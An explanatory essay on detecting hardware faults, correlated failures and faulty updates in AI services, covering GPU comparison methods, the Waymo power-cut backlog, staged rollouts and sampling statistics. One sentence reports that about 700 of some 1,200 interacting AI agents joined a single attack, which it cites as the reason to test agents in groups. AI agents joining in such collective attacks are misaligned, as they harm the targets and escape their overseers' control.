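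To find faulty GPUs, the engineers give the same training data to two groups of GPUs and compare the results exactly. This works only if healthy chips always produce identical results, so they first had to remove every source of random variation from the software. They report that this hardly slowed training and cut debugging time by 70%. The method locates the group where the results first differ, and then the GPU within it. On two faulty GPUs, recording every intermediate result made errors less frequent, so close inspection could hide the problem, as it could with Anthropic's compiler bug.

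Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a similar comparison within one server, where a vote among the GPUs identifies the one whose result differs from all the others. Voting works well because a worn-out circuit is normally confined to one GPU, whereas all of them would share a compiler bug. Meta also screens new servers with its check for silent corruption, which it says catches more than twice as much corruption as the manufacturer's tool.

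Even with such tools, confirming a fault can take a lot of work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. Engineers often had to investigate them by hand.

Most of this evidence comes from training, where one wrong number can spread to the whole model. When a deployed model answers users, a faulty chip would mainly harm the requests it handled. A company could look for faulty chips by sending the same prompt to every chip and comparing the replies. Replies also vary with the other requests in a batch, so an exact comparison requires the same batch each time or software that removes this variation.

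### Many copies failing at once

A fault on one server is hard to find but affects few users, whereas a difficulty that every copy of a system meets at the same moment can affect many. Testing each copy separately would not reveal that they fail together, as with the two pumps that both stop on cold mornings.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo, its driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller.

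Normal operation would not reveal this weakness. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 1,000 taxis needs a minute of help once every 100 minutes, at unrelated times. On average ten need help at any moment, and 20 staff are enough about 99.8% of the time. If a power cut makes 300 taxis ask for help in the same minute, the last one waits about 15 minutes. Hiring five more staff would barely help. The company needs to simulate a power cut like this, or change the rule so that fewer taxis have to ask.

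Copies can also fail together because they influence one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 interacting agents joined one attack. Testing agents one at a time can't measure a risk that comes from their interaction, so a tester has to run them in groups and count each group as one trial.

A software update can also affect every copy at once, but the operator controls its timing. Releasing it to a random 1% of users first limits the damage and creates a comparison group. If the service receives 100,000 requests an hour, about 1,000 an hour go to the new version. If requests are independent and scoring is reliable, a fall in success from 80% to 70% would take less than 20 minutes to detect, and a fall to 77% about three hours. If each user sends 20 requests and results from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the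 design effect is 2.9. Detection then requires 2.9 times as many requests, so the fall to 77% would take nearly nine hours to detect.

Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025 and still missed the faults. It has since promised gradual rollouts with longer waiting periods for any change that might reduce its models' intelligence. The waiting period has to be long enough for the fault to appear. For example, half an hour of testing cannot reveal a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour.

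### Methods for a service that keeps changing

Random sampling remains valid for requests that a service has already answered, but a sample of past requests doesn't cover future ones. ISO's rule that lets a buyer skip inspections after ten good lots makes sense for a stable factory, but much less sense for a service whose software may change before the tenth result is in.

Comparing results with last month's is risky for the same reason. Suppose a model succeeds on 82% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If hard questions grow from 10% to 15% of traffic, the overall success rate falls by 1.1 points although nothing is broken. That is 14 times the fall caused by the fault in the earlier example, which affected 0.8% of requests. Comparing two groups of servers during the same hour avoids this problem if the company assigns requests to them at random.

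Asking the same test questions every hour also removes the effect of changing users and makes cumulative sum charts and scan statistics easier to apply, because the normal level stays roughly constant until the software changes. However, the test needs regular additions from recent traffic, or it will gradually stop representing current users.

The design effect is harder to apply here because the relevant groups depend on the fault. Sticky routing concentrated bad answers in certain users, the compiler bug in certain batch sizes, and the deleted reasoning in certain sessions. A correlation estimated from one incident may be useless in the next. The company can prepare by spreading its samples over users, servers, hours and software versions, and recording these with each result so engineers can regroup the data later.

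Methods that estimate unmeasured places from their neighbours are less promising here. A thin spot on a pipe makes thinning nearby more likely, but a fault on server 41 is no evidence of one on server 42 unless they share a chip type, a configuration or an update. Those shared features are therefore a better guide than server numbers to where else the fault might be.

A company can also test its monitoring by putting a deliberately faulty version of its service on 0.8% of its servers, sending them only artificial requests so that no customer is harmed, and measuring how long the alarms take to go off. If no alarm goes off, engineers can check whether the tests reached those servers and, if they did, whether the scoring marked the bad answers as good.
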